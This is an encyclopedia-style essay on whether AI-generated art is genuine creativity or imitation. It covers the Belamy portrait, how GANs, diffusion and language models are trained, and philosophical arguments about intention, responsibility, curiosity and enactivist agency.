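# AI-generated art: mind-like activity or imitation? The debate over emulation

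## What emulation means and how generative systems make pictures and text

AI-generated art is the pictures, music and writing that generative models produce. A generative model is a computer system that engineers train on many examples, usually human-made, until it can make new items resembling them. People often cannot tell these items from human work, and philosophers disagree about what to conclude from this. Some hold that the system does something like what an artist or writer does, while others hold that it reproduces the look of an activity whose aims belong entirely to people.

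The *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy* brought the disagreement to a wide public in 2018, when it became the first piece of AI art to go on sale at a major auction house. It shows a stout man with blurred features, in a dark frock coat and white collar, surrounded by patches of bare canvas. Hugo Caselles-Dupré, Pierre Fautrel and Gauthier Vernier, three friends in Paris who work as Obvious, produced it as one of eleven portraits of an invented family. The lot description that Art & Object (2018) published in August estimated its price at $7,000 to $10,000 and described it as "not the product of a human mind". Christie's wrote in *Obvious and the interface between art and artificial intelligence* that an artificial intelligence had created it. The portrait sold for $432,500 on 25 October.

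Obvious used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which is a pair of neural networks (mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers). Caselles-Dupré told Christie's that the group had supplied 15,000 portraits from the fourteenth century to the twentieth. One network, the generator, turns a string of random numbers into a picture. The other, the discriminator, takes a picture and outputs the probability that it came from the collection of real portraits. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator so that its probabilities become more accurate and adjusting the generator so that its pictures get higher probabilities.

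The canvas carries the formula for this contest in place of an artist's name. The formula adds the averages of log D(x) and log(1 − D(G(z))), where x is a real portrait, z is the random numbers, G(z) is the picture that the generator makes from them, and D is the discriminator's probability. Training adjusts D to raise the sum and G to lower it. The formula therefore measures only whether a picture passes for a member of the collection. Caselles-Dupré attributed the distorted face to the discriminator, which checks for features such as a face and shoulders and is easier to fool than a human eye.

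Other artists who worked with GANs resented the claim about the human mind. In *The AI Art at Christie's Is Not What You Think*, Bailey (2018) interviewed Caselles-Dupré and quoted Robbie Barrat, who had earlier trained a GAN on historical portraits. Barrat pointed out that a person chose the data, designed the network, trained it and picked from the results. Obvious had written no code of its own. The algorithm came from the researcher Ian Goodfellow, and the program that collected portraits from the website Wikiart came from Barrat. Caselles-Dupré blamed "clumsy communication" for the early talk of machine creativity and regretted the phrase "created by artificial intelligence", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Christie's Is First to Sell Art Made by Artificial Intelligence*.

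Still, nobody at Obvious chose the sitter's sex, his clothes or the picture's colours, as the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn points out in *Just Fake! Why Generative AI Art is a Myth*, on the Blog of the APA. She therefore classes the portrait as generative art, as opposed to AI-assisted art, in which the system is a tool like a brush or a typewriter. Caselles-Dupré told Christie's that the artist was the machine if the word means whoever makes the image, and Obvious if it means whoever has a vision to share.

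### Five questions about one picture

People arguing about an AI-generated picture tend to mix up five questions: whether the picture is art, whether the system is creative, whether it understands what it makes, whether it has aims, and whether it is conscious.

Whether the Belamy portrait is art depends on what makes any object a work of art. Misselhorn doubts that testing viewers can settle this, since Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain* is a work of art and looks exactly like an ordinary urinal. She reports one such test from the 1960s, in which the engineer Michael Noll showed people a computer-generated picture in the style of Piet Mondrian beside a real Mondrian. Only a minority could tell which was which, and most preferred the computer's picture. Misselhorn thinks the Belamy portrait is not art, but whether or not she is right, her view does not explain what the computer did.

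The remaining questions are about the system. It is creative if it brings about something new and valuable, and perhaps only if it does so in the right way. It understands if anything in it grasps, for example, that certain patches of paint are a face, or that a plain white collar suggests a clergyman. It has an aim if its behaviour is organised to bring about a particular state of affairs and it changes its methods when circumstances change. It is conscious if it has any experience at all.

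An answer to one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, a cat stalking a bird has an aim but creates nothing, and a person drifting off to sleep is conscious without pursuing anything. The debate over emulation concerns creativity, understanding and aims. Theories of art and of consciousness matter to it only when someone uses them to support a claim about one of those three.

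### Senses of "emulation"

Caselles-Dupré told Christie's that Obvious chose portraits because they best illustrated the point that "algorithms are able to emulate creativity". Emulation here means reproducing the performance or the product of an activity. People disagree about whether a system that does this also reproduces the aims behind the activity. Philosophers have no settled name for this dispute, but "emulation" suits it because the word leaves that question open.

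Other words presuppose an answer to the question of whether a system is only imitating. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) observes that describing a system's behaviour as mimicry assumes that nothing beyond imitation is going on. Saying that a system "creates" assumes that it does more than imitate.

Psychologists use "emulation" more narrowly, for one way of learning from others. An animal or child imitates when it copies what a demonstrator does, and emulates when it reproduces the result by a method it works out itself. To distinguish the two, Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2010), in *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings*, used a peanut at the bottom of a narrow upright tube. A chimpanzee can reach the peanut only by taking water into its mouth from a drinker and spitting it into the tube until the peanut floats up. None of the chimpanzees in the study had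 done this before. Thirteen of them watched another chimpanzee do it, and fourteen watched a person pour water into the tube from a bottle, which the chimpanzees did not have.

Five animals in the spitting group and three in the bottle group got the peanut. Both groups did better than chimpanzees that saw no demonstration, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The three successful animals in the bottle group had never seen anyone spit into the tube, so they cannot have copied the action. They had seen that rising water brings up the peanut, and they found their own way to add water. The numbers are small, and Tennie and colleagues do not rule out that chimpanzees sometimes copy actions too.

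*Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching* reports that later studies complicated the early view that chimpanzees emulate while children imitate. Psychologists also disagree about whether emulation requires any grasp of the demonstrator's goal. *The direct perception hypothesis* cites 18-month-old children who watched an adult try and fail to do something and then completed the action themselves. The children could not have been copying a result, because they had not seen one. "Outcome copying" is a safer name for what psychologists mean by emulation, because it distinguishes their sense from the wider one.

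Computer scientists have since adopted the psychologists' word, but with a different meaning. In *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, a survey of how machine learning mirrors human learning from others, Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024) tentatively suggest that the training of language models is "emulation" and falls short of true imitation, meaning that the model reproduces what people did without modelling why they did it. Their evidence is indirect. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on over 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while an average twelve-year-old has encountered roughly 100 million. A learner that missed the intent behind the text might well need that much more of it. Hillier and colleagues add that some researchers think language models understand other minds and that others dispute this.

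Tennie and colleagues define an emulator as ignoring the demonstrator's actions, whereas Hillier and colleagues define it as copying both the actions and the results but not the intention. Neither definition fits generative models exactly. A written sentence is the writer's product and also a fairly complete record of the order in which its words are to be read, so for text there is little difference between copying the action and copying the outcome. The difference is clear for paintings, because an image model trains on finished pictures and gets no record of the brushstrokes. In that respect the model resembles the chimpanzees who never saw the spitting.

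In *Are people smarter than machines?*, Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2020) reserve "emulation" for matching human abilities themselves and say that machines only simulate human rule-following. They doubt that anyone can define emulation in this strong sense and would rather ask how useful a machine is at a given task.

### Simulations and instances

A simulation represents or resembles a thing without being an instance of it. The philosopher John Haugeland explained the distinction with diamonds. A simulated diamond, such as one made of glass, only looks like a diamond. A synthetic diamond is made in a laboratory but is a real diamond, because it has the same carbon crystal structure as a natural one. Something artificial can therefore be a real instance of a thing, whoever or whatever made it.

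John Searle, a philosopher who denied that running a program is enough for a mind, observed that a computer simulation of a fire burns nothing down and that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, replies that this does not hold for everything a computer does. A program that carries out arithmetic does real arithmetic, and one that composes in the style of Bach writes real music, whether or not the music is good or sounds like Bach.

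Chemistry can settle whether a stone is a diamond, but there is no agreed test for creativity or understanding, and their origin may also matter. Daniel Dennett noted that a chemically perfect imitation of a Château Latour is still a fake, whereas any vodka is real vodka. Paintings can be like the wine, since an atom-for-atom copy of a Picasso is a forgery. A generated portrait is certainly a picture, but people dispute whether the process that produced it is an instance of what painters do.

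*Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026), which takes up the same problem for conversation, distinguishes two kinds of simulation. One is pretence or performance, as when an actor plays a surgeon. The other is the kind scientists run to study a process they cannot observe directly, as with a model of a storm. The paper also argues that concluding a machine's conversation is only simulated means assuming that conversation requires consciousness and lived intention. It objects that people often make this assumption without defending it.

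### How generative models learn and run

Other methods have largely replaced GANs since 2018. Most current systems begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict or reconstruct human-made data.

For text, the task is to predict the next token. The software feeds the model a passage, say "the sitter wears a white", and the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software then looks up the token that the human writer used. If that was "collar", and the model had given it a probability of 0.20, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of 0.20, or about 1.61. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts each of the model's billions of adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. The next time, the model might give "collar" a probability of 0.25, for a penalty of 1.39. Over trillions of tokens, the model's probabilities come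 closer to the way people continue such passages.

The trained model writes by repeating the same kind of prediction. A program picks one token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the passage and feeds the longer passage back into the model. The same opening can therefore lead to different texts. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token in text that people wrote, so truth and quality affect the training penalty only as far as they help predict what people write.

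Image diffusion models are trained on finished pictures, usually with captions. The software takes a picture from the training set and mixes in random noise, anywhere from a faint grain to complete static. In a common version, the noisy picture equals *a* times the original plus *b* times the noise, with *a*² + *b*² = 1, so the original fades as the noise increases. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and estimates the noise. Because the software added the noise, it can compare this estimate with the actual noise. The penalty is the squared difference between the two, and gradient descent reduces it as before. A good estimate of the noise also gives a good estimate of the original picture, because subtracting the noise leaves the picture.

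Generation starts from pure static. The network estimates the noise, using the user's prompt in place of the caption, and a program removes part of that noise and passes the slightly cleaner picture back to the network. After dozens of rounds, the static has become a picture. Large shapes form first and details later. Different static gives a different picture for the same prompt. The network was in effect trained to restore existing pictures, mostly made by people, and in generation it applies what it learned to static that never contained a picture.

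Pretraining leaves a language model that continues text, which is not always what a user wants. A question, after all, may continue with five more questions. Developers therefore go on to reinforcement learning, which is training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a higher score. Hillier and colleagues describe the usual version with human feedback in three steps:

- People write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to match them. This is behavioural cloning, which means training a system to do what a demonstrator did in each recorded situation.
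- People compare the model's outputs, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give a higher number to the output they prefer. Its target is the raters' judgement.
- The language model produces answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and the software makes high-scoring answers more probable. The target is now the score, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model.

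Developers do not need human raters when a computer can check the result. In mathematics, for example, the model attempts a problem many times, a program compares its final answers with the known one, and training makes the sequences of tokens that led to correct answers more likely. Because the score depends only on the final answer, the model may learn steps that no person demonstrated. Unlike pretraining, which rewards a model for matching existing data, this training rewards it for achieving a result. People disagree about whether this gives the model aims of its own.

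A tool-using agent is a language model inside a loop. A program gives the model a task, a list of tools, such as a web search or an image generator, and a written format for using each. When the model produces text in that format, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. An agent asked to make a poster might write a prompt for the image generator, receive a picture with a misspelt title and send a corrected prompt. The loop ends when the model's output marks the task as finished or the program reaches a limit. Usually, the model's adjustable numbers do not change during the loop, and it receives the task only as text.

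Developers train models for this work to match records of tasks that people or other models carried out. They also use reinforcement learning, which scores the model on whether it completed the task. RT-2, a model that controls robots, is an example of the first method. Its developers trained it to predict the next token in human demonstrations combined with questions and answers from the web, with some tokens standing for movements.

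### The standard definition of creativity

Whether a system is creative depends on what creativity is, so none of this settles the question. Most psychologists and many philosophers start from the standard definition, that creativity is the production of something both new and valuable. This definition excludes a page of random letters, which is almost certainly new but useless, and a faithful copy of a Rembrandt, which may be valuable but is not new.

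Newness and value are both open to argument. A thing can be new to its maker or new in history. Ahmed Elgammal, who directs a laboratory for art and AI at Rutgers University, tried to build newness into the training with a variant of the GAN designed to depart from the paintings in its data set. Value is harder to establish. Elgammal asked people how inspiring they found works of human and machine art and saw very little difference in their responses. Auction prices are a weaker guide. Bailey expected the Belamy portrait to fetch at least three times its estimate, largely because of the press coverage, while Barrat thought it an "uninspired low-res GAN generation".

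The standard definition of creativity sets conditions on the product but not on the maker's mind, so a system with no intentions could meet it. Some philosophers therefore add an intentional agency condition, under which only a being that acts on its own intentions can be creative.

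## The view that AI art is imitation because nothing in the system intends it

Philosophers who hold the intentional agency condition often use it to argue that AI art only imitates creative work:

1. Being creative requires acting on intentions of one's own.
2. Generative systems have no intentions of their own.
3. Therefore, generative systems are not creative.

Someone who accepts this argument can still admit that a generated picture is new and beautiful. On this view, the system produces the kind of work creative people produce, but without intending to. The psychologist Mark Runco calls this "pseudo-creativity", according to *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026), a preprint by Pearson, Dennis and Cheong that rejects the argument.

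The claim that generative systems have no intentions usually rests on an account of agency that *Creativity, Agency, and AI* outlines. On this account, agency is the capacity for intentional action, which is thought to require mental states, and a machine may be unable to have these. The chapter then questions whether this account supports the conclusion as easily as it seems to.

### Why creativity might require intention

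The philosopher Berys Gaut describes someone who walks through a studio and accidentally knocks over a set of paints, which spill onto a canvas and form a beautiful and original painting. The painting is new and valuable, so it meets the standard definition of creativity. But Gaut thinks the person was not creative, because the painting came about purely by luck.

Gaut also gives the example of a tree, which may grow an elegant and distinctive canopy but has no beliefs or desires, so in his view it does not act at all and cannot act creatively. Brainard, in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, agrees and repeats two more of Gaut's examples from nature: the oyster that makes a pearl and the movements of the earth that make diamonds. Creative people, by contrast, have "flair", according to Gaut. They work with a purpose, understand their field, judge whether a rule suits the case at hand,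 and evaluate the work well enough to know when to continue, change course or stop.

Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, defend a potentially less demanding condition, that a creative thing must be the non-accidental result of someone's agency. Some of their evidence comes from how people talk. It seems nonsensical to call a sunset creative, although a sunset can be beautiful. It also sounds contradictory to say that Picasso's *Guernica* is creative but nobody is responsible for it, or that the special theory of relativity is creative but Einstein deserves no credit for it.

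Paul and Stokes then consider how people defend such judgements. An admirer who calls Jackson Pollock's *White Light* creative would probably explain how Pollock dripped and threw paint onto a canvas on the floor, what he wanted the painting to express, and how he departed from cubism and surrealism. Most of this explanation is about what Pollock did and meant to do, even though the admirer was praising the painting.

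Paul and Stokes's last argument uses two imaginary worlds. In one, beautiful objects, tools and solutions to problems simply appear whenever people need them. In the other, the inhabitants produce these things themselves, but by instinct, as easily as people breathe and without intending to. Paul and Stokes think there is no creativity in either world. They think none of their arguments is conclusive alone, but that together the arguments make a strong case.

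Stokes and Paul argue that anyone who calls a picture creative is also assuming something about how it came about. In *Computer creativity is a matter of agency* (Institute of Arts and Ideas, 2021), they test this on readers by presenting a series of pictures by "an up-and-coming visual artist" who takes requests from fans, then revealing that the artist is a computer program. They expect readers to still find the pictures serene or arresting but to hesitate to call the program creative. They conclude cautiously that it is "not at all clear" that such programs are agents, which is weaker than saying that they are not.

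Pearson and colleagues describe a 2022 survey by Caterina Moruzzi in which people rated artificial agents below humans for both agency and creativity, and the two ratings tended to go together. This is some evidence that people treat agency as a condition of creativity, but a generally low opinion of machines could also lower both ratings.

### Whether the examples show that intention is needed

The spilled painting came about by luck, and nobody intended it. Either fact could explain why the person who knocked over the paints was not creative. To tell which one matters, we need an example that involves neither luck nor intention.

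Brainard points out that her houseplants grow towards the window neither by accident nor intentionally. She uses the plants to counter an argument in favour of AI. She had asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for a sentence that nobody had written before, and it gave her one about two unicorns dancing under a cotton candy sky. The image generator Dall-E 2 then turned the sentence into four pictures. These results were not accidents but, as with the plants, it does not follow that either system intended them.

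Brainard is right about this, but her distinction weakens the argument from spilled paint. If things can happen neither by accident nor by intention, an example of an accident shows only that luck is not enough for creativity. Pearson and colleagues make this objection. A generative system repeatedly produces pictures that fit the prompt, so its results are not flukes, whether or not it intends them. Peter Langland-Hassan, whose work they build on, compares a trained network to a tuned guitar, whose strings sound in harmony although they have no intentions.

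The tree is a better example for defenders of the condition, because a tree does not grow its canopy by luck. If the tree is still not creative, something other than luck must explain why. But a tree lacks many things besides intentions. For example, it does not compare possible canopies, and it has no ideas to combine, so the example does not show which of these absences matters.

The same difficulty affects the sunset. Paul and Stokes list six accounts of the process that creativity requires, and agency is only one of them. On the others, the process must:

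- lack a clear and readily identifiable path to a solution;
- include some blind variation, such as guesswork;
- be partly independent of the maker's intentions and existing knowledge;
- involve more than copying a product or someone else's method;
- lead to surprising results, for example by exploring or changing a system of ideas.

A sunset does not explore ideas, so the last account can exclude it without mentioning agency. Paul and Stokes acknowledge that some of their arguments might support other accounts equally well, and they invite readers to treat agency as a placeholder. Their examples are therefore better evidence that the process matters than that it must include intention.

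In *Can AI create with flair*, Helliwell raises a similar doubt about another of Gaut's examples. Gaut holds that a merely mechanical search isn't creative because it is done without understanding or skill. Helliwell replies that a person can search mechanically while fully understanding the search. If so, understanding doesn't separate creative searches from mechanical ones.

The world of instinctive producers comes closest to isolating intention, since its inhabitants reliably make valuable things and lack only the intention to make them. But Paul and Stokes describe them as "preformatted, or hardwired", which suggests that they could not have made anything else. That might be why a reader would deny that they are creative. The denial would be less obviously right if they learned from what they made and kept coming up with things unlike anything before. A defender of the intention requirement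 can answer that such beings would seem to be trying things out, and so would be acting with intention.

Pearson and colleagues also question whether people talk as Paul and Stokes think. Some writers call the arrangement of a tree's branches creative, and others call evolution creative. Pearson and colleagues searched books and news articles up to 2022 and found a recent rise in the phrase "creative AI". The rise is weak evidence about what people believe. Pearson and colleagues admit that some of these uses may come from people denying that AI is creative. The phrase can also mean AI for creative work, just as a painter's brush and palette are, as Brainard notes, creative tools.

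Stronger evidence comes from philosophers such as Langland-Hassan, who call current systems creative while explicitly denying that such systems need intentions, so they have not just overlooked the condition or mistaken the system for a person. Brainard replies that "creative" has more than one meaning. She grants that AI produces new and valuable things, but says she is interested in a richer kind of creativity that people prize in one another. Evidence about how people use the word therefore does not refute her conclusion, but she still has to explain why the richer kind requires intention.

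### Praise and responsibility

Paul and Stokes argue that calling someone creative is a form of praise. It makes sense to praise people only for what they are responsible for, and they are responsible for a work only if they made it through their own agency. A system that is not responsible for its pictures therefore cannot be creative, however good the pictures are.

This depends on the kind of praise involved. People can praise a sunset as breathtaking without thinking it is responsible for its colours, but giving credit implies responsibility. The argument works only if "creative" gives credit. The sentence about Einstein suggests that it does, at least when applied to people, but it is disputed whether the word must also give credit when applied to a machine.

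Langland-Hassan thinks that people link creativity with praise only because they happen to like praising artists, and that the meaning of "creative" does not require the link. Pearson and colleagues find this too dismissive, because calling an AI system creative also seems to be a kind of praise. If so, people already praise systems they do not hold responsible. Paul and Stokes could say that this praise is misplaced or that it belongs to the engineers.

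Pearson and colleagues also mention that people may call the design of a torture device creative while condemning its designer. Defenders of the praise argument can accept this, since one can credit a person's ingenuity without approving of its purpose. The example suggests that the responsibility in question is not moral goodness.

Brainard asks what kind of responsibility creativity requires. Causing something is not enough, and neither is doing it on purpose. Someone who wakes with a stiff arm and stretches it in a way that is new to them acts intentionally, without copying anyone or following a routine, but has not achieved anything creative in her richer sense. She considers two stronger kinds of responsibility.

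The weaker of these comes from the philosopher Gary Watson. In his sense, an action is attributable to someone if it expresses their values. A scientist's new hypothesis can show her commitment to understanding nature, even if nobody would blame her for a bad one. Brainard compares this with a sonnet in praise of cheese that ChatGPT wrote at her request. ChatGPT took on her goal in the sense that it did the task, but she finds it implausible that the sonnet revealed any values of ChatGPT's. The sonnet is funny and full of affection for cheese, but she does not think ChatGPT has a sense of humour or appreciates cheese.

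The cheese sonnet is not an ideal test, however, because a copywriter who hates cheese could write the same poem for an advertisement. Brainard could answer that the copywriter's choices would still express something about her, such as her taste in jokes or her pride in a neat rhyme. We would then need to know whether anything in the system works like taste or pride, which we cannot determine from the poem alone.

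The philosopher Susan Wolf describes a deeper kind of responsibility for art. In a lecture, Wolf (2016) argues that aesthetic responsibility is like moral responsibility in some ways and different in others. Brainard discusses her example of El Greco, who painted figures with strangely elongated bodies. Suppose an astigmatism prevented him from seeing that they were elongated. He would still have painted them intentionally, but Wolf thinks we should judge him differently, because he could not see in the pictures what we see in them. By this standard, ChatGPT is not responsible for the sonnet's merits, since it cannot taste or enjoy cheese.

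Wolf's example gives defenders a good reason to treat an artist and an image model differently even when their pictures look the same. But El Greco's intentions are the same in both versions of the story, while what he perceives and understands differs. If Wolf is right, intention is not sufficient for this kind of responsibility, and the objection to AI becomes largely about understanding.

Another reason to deny that AI is responsible is that it does not choose its own goals. Brainard takes this point from Elena Popa, and notes that ChatGPT did not decide to write about cheese. Many human artists also work to order, and a portrait painter may have no say in the sitter, size or deadline. But the painter could have refused, and probably accepted for reasons of her own, such as needing the money. The objection is therefore more convincing as a claim about where an artist's reasons come from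 than about who chose the subject.

### Whether the intention must be conscious

Pearson and colleagues define the intentional agency condition as requiring conscious intention. They object that artists often have no clear idea of what they are making and cannot explain afterwards how they made it.

The philosopher Adrian Currie gives an example from his family. His mother used to serve sausages stuffed with mashed potato and baked with cheese on top. She called them "dream boats", partly because she said the idea had come to her in a dream. Currie considers this a singularly creative act, even though she was asleep when she had the idea. A defender of the view can correctly reply that she was awake when she decided the idea was worth trying and cooked it. But the idea was the new part of the dish, and most of the rest was ordinary cooking.

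Pollock presents a similar problem because he claimed to paint in a kind of trance, and left handprints, footprints and cigarette butts in his work without noticing. Paul and Stokes still use him as an example of intentional agency, because he chose to work this way, had a purpose in doing so and kept evaluating the painting. On this view, a work can be intentional as a whole even if the artist did not consciously intend every mark.

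Defenders of the condition need not require consciousness, and Paul and Stokes state their version in terms of intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on creativity also treats whether the creative process is conscious and whether it must express the creator's agency as separate questions. So the dream and the trance count against the version that Pearson and colleagues attack, but not clearly against the one that Paul and Stokes defend.

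The intention also cannot be a detailed plan. Gaut himself holds that people being creative cannot know precisely, in advance, both what they are aiming at and how to achieve it. Picasso is reported to have said, "To know what you're going to draw, you have to begin drawing." *Creativity, Spontaneity, and Merit* describes how someone can have an aim without such a plan. A painter may want a smile to look enigmatic without knowing what would make it so, and recognise only after many attempts that certain strokes would do it.

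Pearson and colleagues say that AI systems appear unable to represent or desire their results before producing them. If being unable to picture the finished work does not disqualify Picasso, it cannot disqualify an AI system. Desire matters more to the claim that generative systems have no intentions, because a painter can want a smile to turn out enigmatic and reject attempts that fail.

Part of Brainard's argument is that GPT-4, the language model behind one version of ChatGPT, could not work the way the philosopher Monroe Beardsley said artists do. Beardsley described artists as criticising their work at every stage and accepting or rejecting each new idea based on what they have already done. Brainard drew on a report by Microsoft researchers that GPT-4 had no equivalent of a scratchpad for working through steps before it answered, and did not go back over its answers unless a user asked.

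She was writing in the summer of 2023 and limited her claims to the models available then. Developers have since trained many language models to write out intermediate steps, in which the models sometimes correct themselves. An agent that sends a new prompt because a poster's title is misspelt is also rejecting a draft. This does not prove that these systems have intentions, but critics can no longer deny it on the grounds that the systems never revise their work.

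Defenders therefore face a trade-off. If creativity requires conscious intention, it is easier to argue that AI systems lack it, but harder to explain creative dreams and trances. If unconscious intentions are enough, those human cases are easier to explain, but a system's lack of consciousness no longer shows that it has no intentions. Some philosophers attribute intentions to any system that is suitably directed towards a goal. Tom McClelland, who thinks that AI can be creative, describes the dispute over whether agency requires consciousness as a "dialectical stalemate". Anyone who drops the consciousness requirement still has to find out whether the system's behaviour is organised around its own aims.

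### Brainard on curiosity

Brainard adds her own condition for creativity, which is that the maker must discover something while working. She describes two carpenters who each build a beautiful dollhouse. One exactly follows an elaborate plan from a library book. The other starts with a vague idea, tries things out and ends up with a dollhouse she could not have foreseen. Brainard considers only the second carpenter creative.

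Brainard concludes from this that creativity always brings some kind of knowledge, understanding or other intellectual gain. She has also argued that creativity requires agency. She says it would be very surprising if the creator's agency had nothing to do with this gain, so creative people must be pursuing it, at least in part. By curiosity, she means the motivation to pursue such gains.

She allows that an AI system may learn, and so may make the intellectual gain, but denies that it is curious. In her view, it does not matter to the system whether it learns anything, and it pursues knowledge only when told to. She supports this with ChatGPT's statement that it has no preferences, which is poor evidence because developers can train a model to produce that statement or its opposite. Her observation that the system acts only on instructions is better evidence, at least for the chatbots she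 discusses.

The inference from discovery to curiosity is open to doubt. A person who runs for the bus every morning may get fitter without running for the sake of fitness, and creative people might likewise learn from their work without being motivated to learn. The example of the carpenters does not settle the matter either, because the two differ in motive as well as method. In Brainard's fuller version, the carpenter who follows the plan is bored and working for pay, while the one who improvises wants to see what she can make.

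Suppose a third carpenter loses the library book, improvises a dollhouse and cares only about getting paid. She seems creative without being curious. Brainard might answer that she still has to want to know which joints will hold and which roof looks right. But if that is enough for curiosity, curiosity is little more than looking for a solution to a problem, and it is less clear that an AI system cannot do that. If curiosity requires caring about learning for its own sake, the example counts against Brainard's condition.

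Brainard accepts that an artificial system could in principle do whatever a brain does, which includes being curious. Since many animals are curious without being especially intelligent, she is not surprised that making AI models more intelligent has not made them curious.

### Thomson-Jones on rules and agency

An older objection to creative computers is that they only follow rules. In 1842 Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. She warned that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

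In *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Thomson-Jones (2026) argues that rule-bound work is creative only if it involves agency. She accepts that traditional artists are sometimes creative while following rules. A composer writing a strict canon, for example, must have each voice repeat the one before it, but can still write something original. Thomson-Jones also accepts that generative AI produces genuinely new things. In her view, however, its rules model certain functions of agency and cannot be rules for instantiating it.

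Thomson-Jones's conclusion requires agency to be more like fire, which a computer can only simulate, than like arithmetic, which it actually performs. If being an agent depends only on how a system selects, pursues and revises its goals, a program that did all of this would be an agent, not just a model of one. Someone who agrees with Thomson-Jones must hold either that agency involves something more, such as experience, or that no set of rules could reproduce all of its functions.

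The first option brings back the disagreement over consciousness. The second is a prediction about what programs can do. Current systems reproduce only some functions of agency, but that would not be enough to establish the prediction. Thomson-Jones's claim is therefore considerably stronger than Brainard's, which concerns only the models of 2023, or Stokes and Paul's, which is that the agency of such programs is unclear.

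### Whether arguments about art apply to creativity

Misselhorn argues on the Blog of the APA that a work of art must have an author who is aesthetically responsible for it. Having an author is part of what makes something art, determines which work it is, and affects how valuable it is as art. She thinks AI lacks this responsibility and will continue to lack it for the foreseeable future, so what it makes by itself is "fake art". A generated picture looks like art but is not, the reverse of Duchamp's *Fountain*.

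She thinks writing a prompt does not usually solve the problem, because it is like commissioning a portrait. The patron is not the portrait's author, and an AI-generated image has no painter who could be its author instead. She allows that very ingenious prompting may count as artistic activity, but says that the result is then AI-assisted art.

Other philosophers think that art requires less. Vlaad (2026) argues that some AI-generated images count as art on contemporary accounts of art, and that it makes more sense to call popular examples bad art than to deny that they are art. This would explain why people find many of these pictures empty, without requiring art to have an author. Misselhorn could reply that even bad art expresses something, whereas nobody expresses anything through fake art.

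Even if Misselhorn is right, AI systems may still be creative, since people can be creative in mathematics or engineering without making art. Her argument applies to creativity only if creativity also requires the kind of responsibility she thinks authors have. The praise argument tries to establish that requirement, and it does not depend on any theory of art.

Matravers, in *There's no such thing as AI art*, sets out how creativity and art might be connected. If consciousness is necessary for creativity and AI is not conscious, then AI is not creative. If creativity is also necessary for producing art, then AI cannot produce art. This reasoning does not work in reverse. Showing that a picture is not art does not show that its maker lacks creativity, because the picture might fail to be art for some other reason.

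Matravers expects AI art to do well if judged on quality alone. He imagines asking an AI to imitate Agatha Christie's novels, Vivaldi's concertos and Titian's paintings, and having moderately expert judges rank the results alongside the originals. He assumes the AI works would do no better or worse. According to the introduction to his essay, the AI works would lack a connection to another mind. A human artist deliberately creates meaning and, unlike an AI system, stakes something on each decision.

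Brainard makes a related point with a remark by the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro, who said that stories are about one person telling another how life feels and asking whether it feels the same to them. She also cites a thought experiment by the computer scientist Simon Colton, in which a company's system composes 10,000 symphonies in an hour, and experts would have called each one a work of genius if a person had written it. Colton predicts that the classical music world would take little interest. He may be right, since listeners who want to share a composer's experience have a reason to prefer music by someone who has had experiences. But they would have this reason even if the system were creative, so it cannot show that the system lacks creativity.

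## The view that creating requires a living body with needs of its own

To argue that generative systems have no aims of their own, one must explain what makes an aim a thing's own. Enactivists, who study the mind as something that living bodies do, offer one explanation. A living thing must keep acting or it will die, so some events are good for it and others are bad, whatever anyone else wants. On this view, aims begin with the need to stay alive. Generative models have no such need, and some enactivists conclude that they can only mimic creative work.

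### How needs give rise to aims

A living body is always breaking down, and it survives by rebuilding itself. Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, call this condition precariousness. An animal short of energy has to move to find food, but moving uses up energy. Birhane and McGann think tensions like this drive all agency. They see the same pattern in conversation, which can break down at any moment unless the speakers keep responding to each other.

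*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) describes the process in a single cell. The cell makes proteins and fats, and it moves nutrients in and waste out through its membrane to keep its interior in a state that lets these molecules fold and fit together. Theorists call this self-manufacture autopoiesis. According to Jaeger, an organism's most basic goal is to keep this process going, and "nobody told it to do so". A car has no such goal, so a cracked windscreen is bad only for the driver.

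Jaeger holds that every organism pursues goals of its own, and that these goals require no thought. He therefore counts even a bacterium that swims towards food as an agent, though it has no intentions. His account conflicts with Gaut's claim that a tree does not act.

### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, use the enactive account to assess language models such as those behind ChatGPT. They take three conditions from a definition of agency that Barandiaran and other colleagues published in 2009:

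- **Individuality:** the system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so separates itself from its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** this process sets standards by which things go well or badly for the system.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the main source of its dealings with its surroundings, and adjusts them according to those standards.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism produces the membrane that separates it from the water. Because the bacterium has to keep doing this, sugar is good for it and certain poisons are bad. It also does the swimming itself. This last condition matters because something can serve a living thing's needs without being its own action, as when a nurse cares for a hospital patient.

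Barandiaran and Almendros think standards can come from habits as well as from metabolism. People have networks of habits that sustain themselves through practice and make up an identity. Someone who identifies as a philosopher, for example, wants to write a good paper and struggles to get the sentences right. This matters for art because a painter's standards usually have little to do with food or safety.

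Barandiaran and Almendros find that language models fail the conditions of individuality and normativity, and partly fail that of interactional asymmetry. Models fail individuality because people build and maintain them, and it is not obvious whether the individual would be the text passing through, the operations that transform it or the hardware underneath. They fail normativity because developers choose the penalty that training reduces, and nothing in a model decays if it does badly. They only partly fail interactional asymmetry because they need a prompt to start but then continue without further input.

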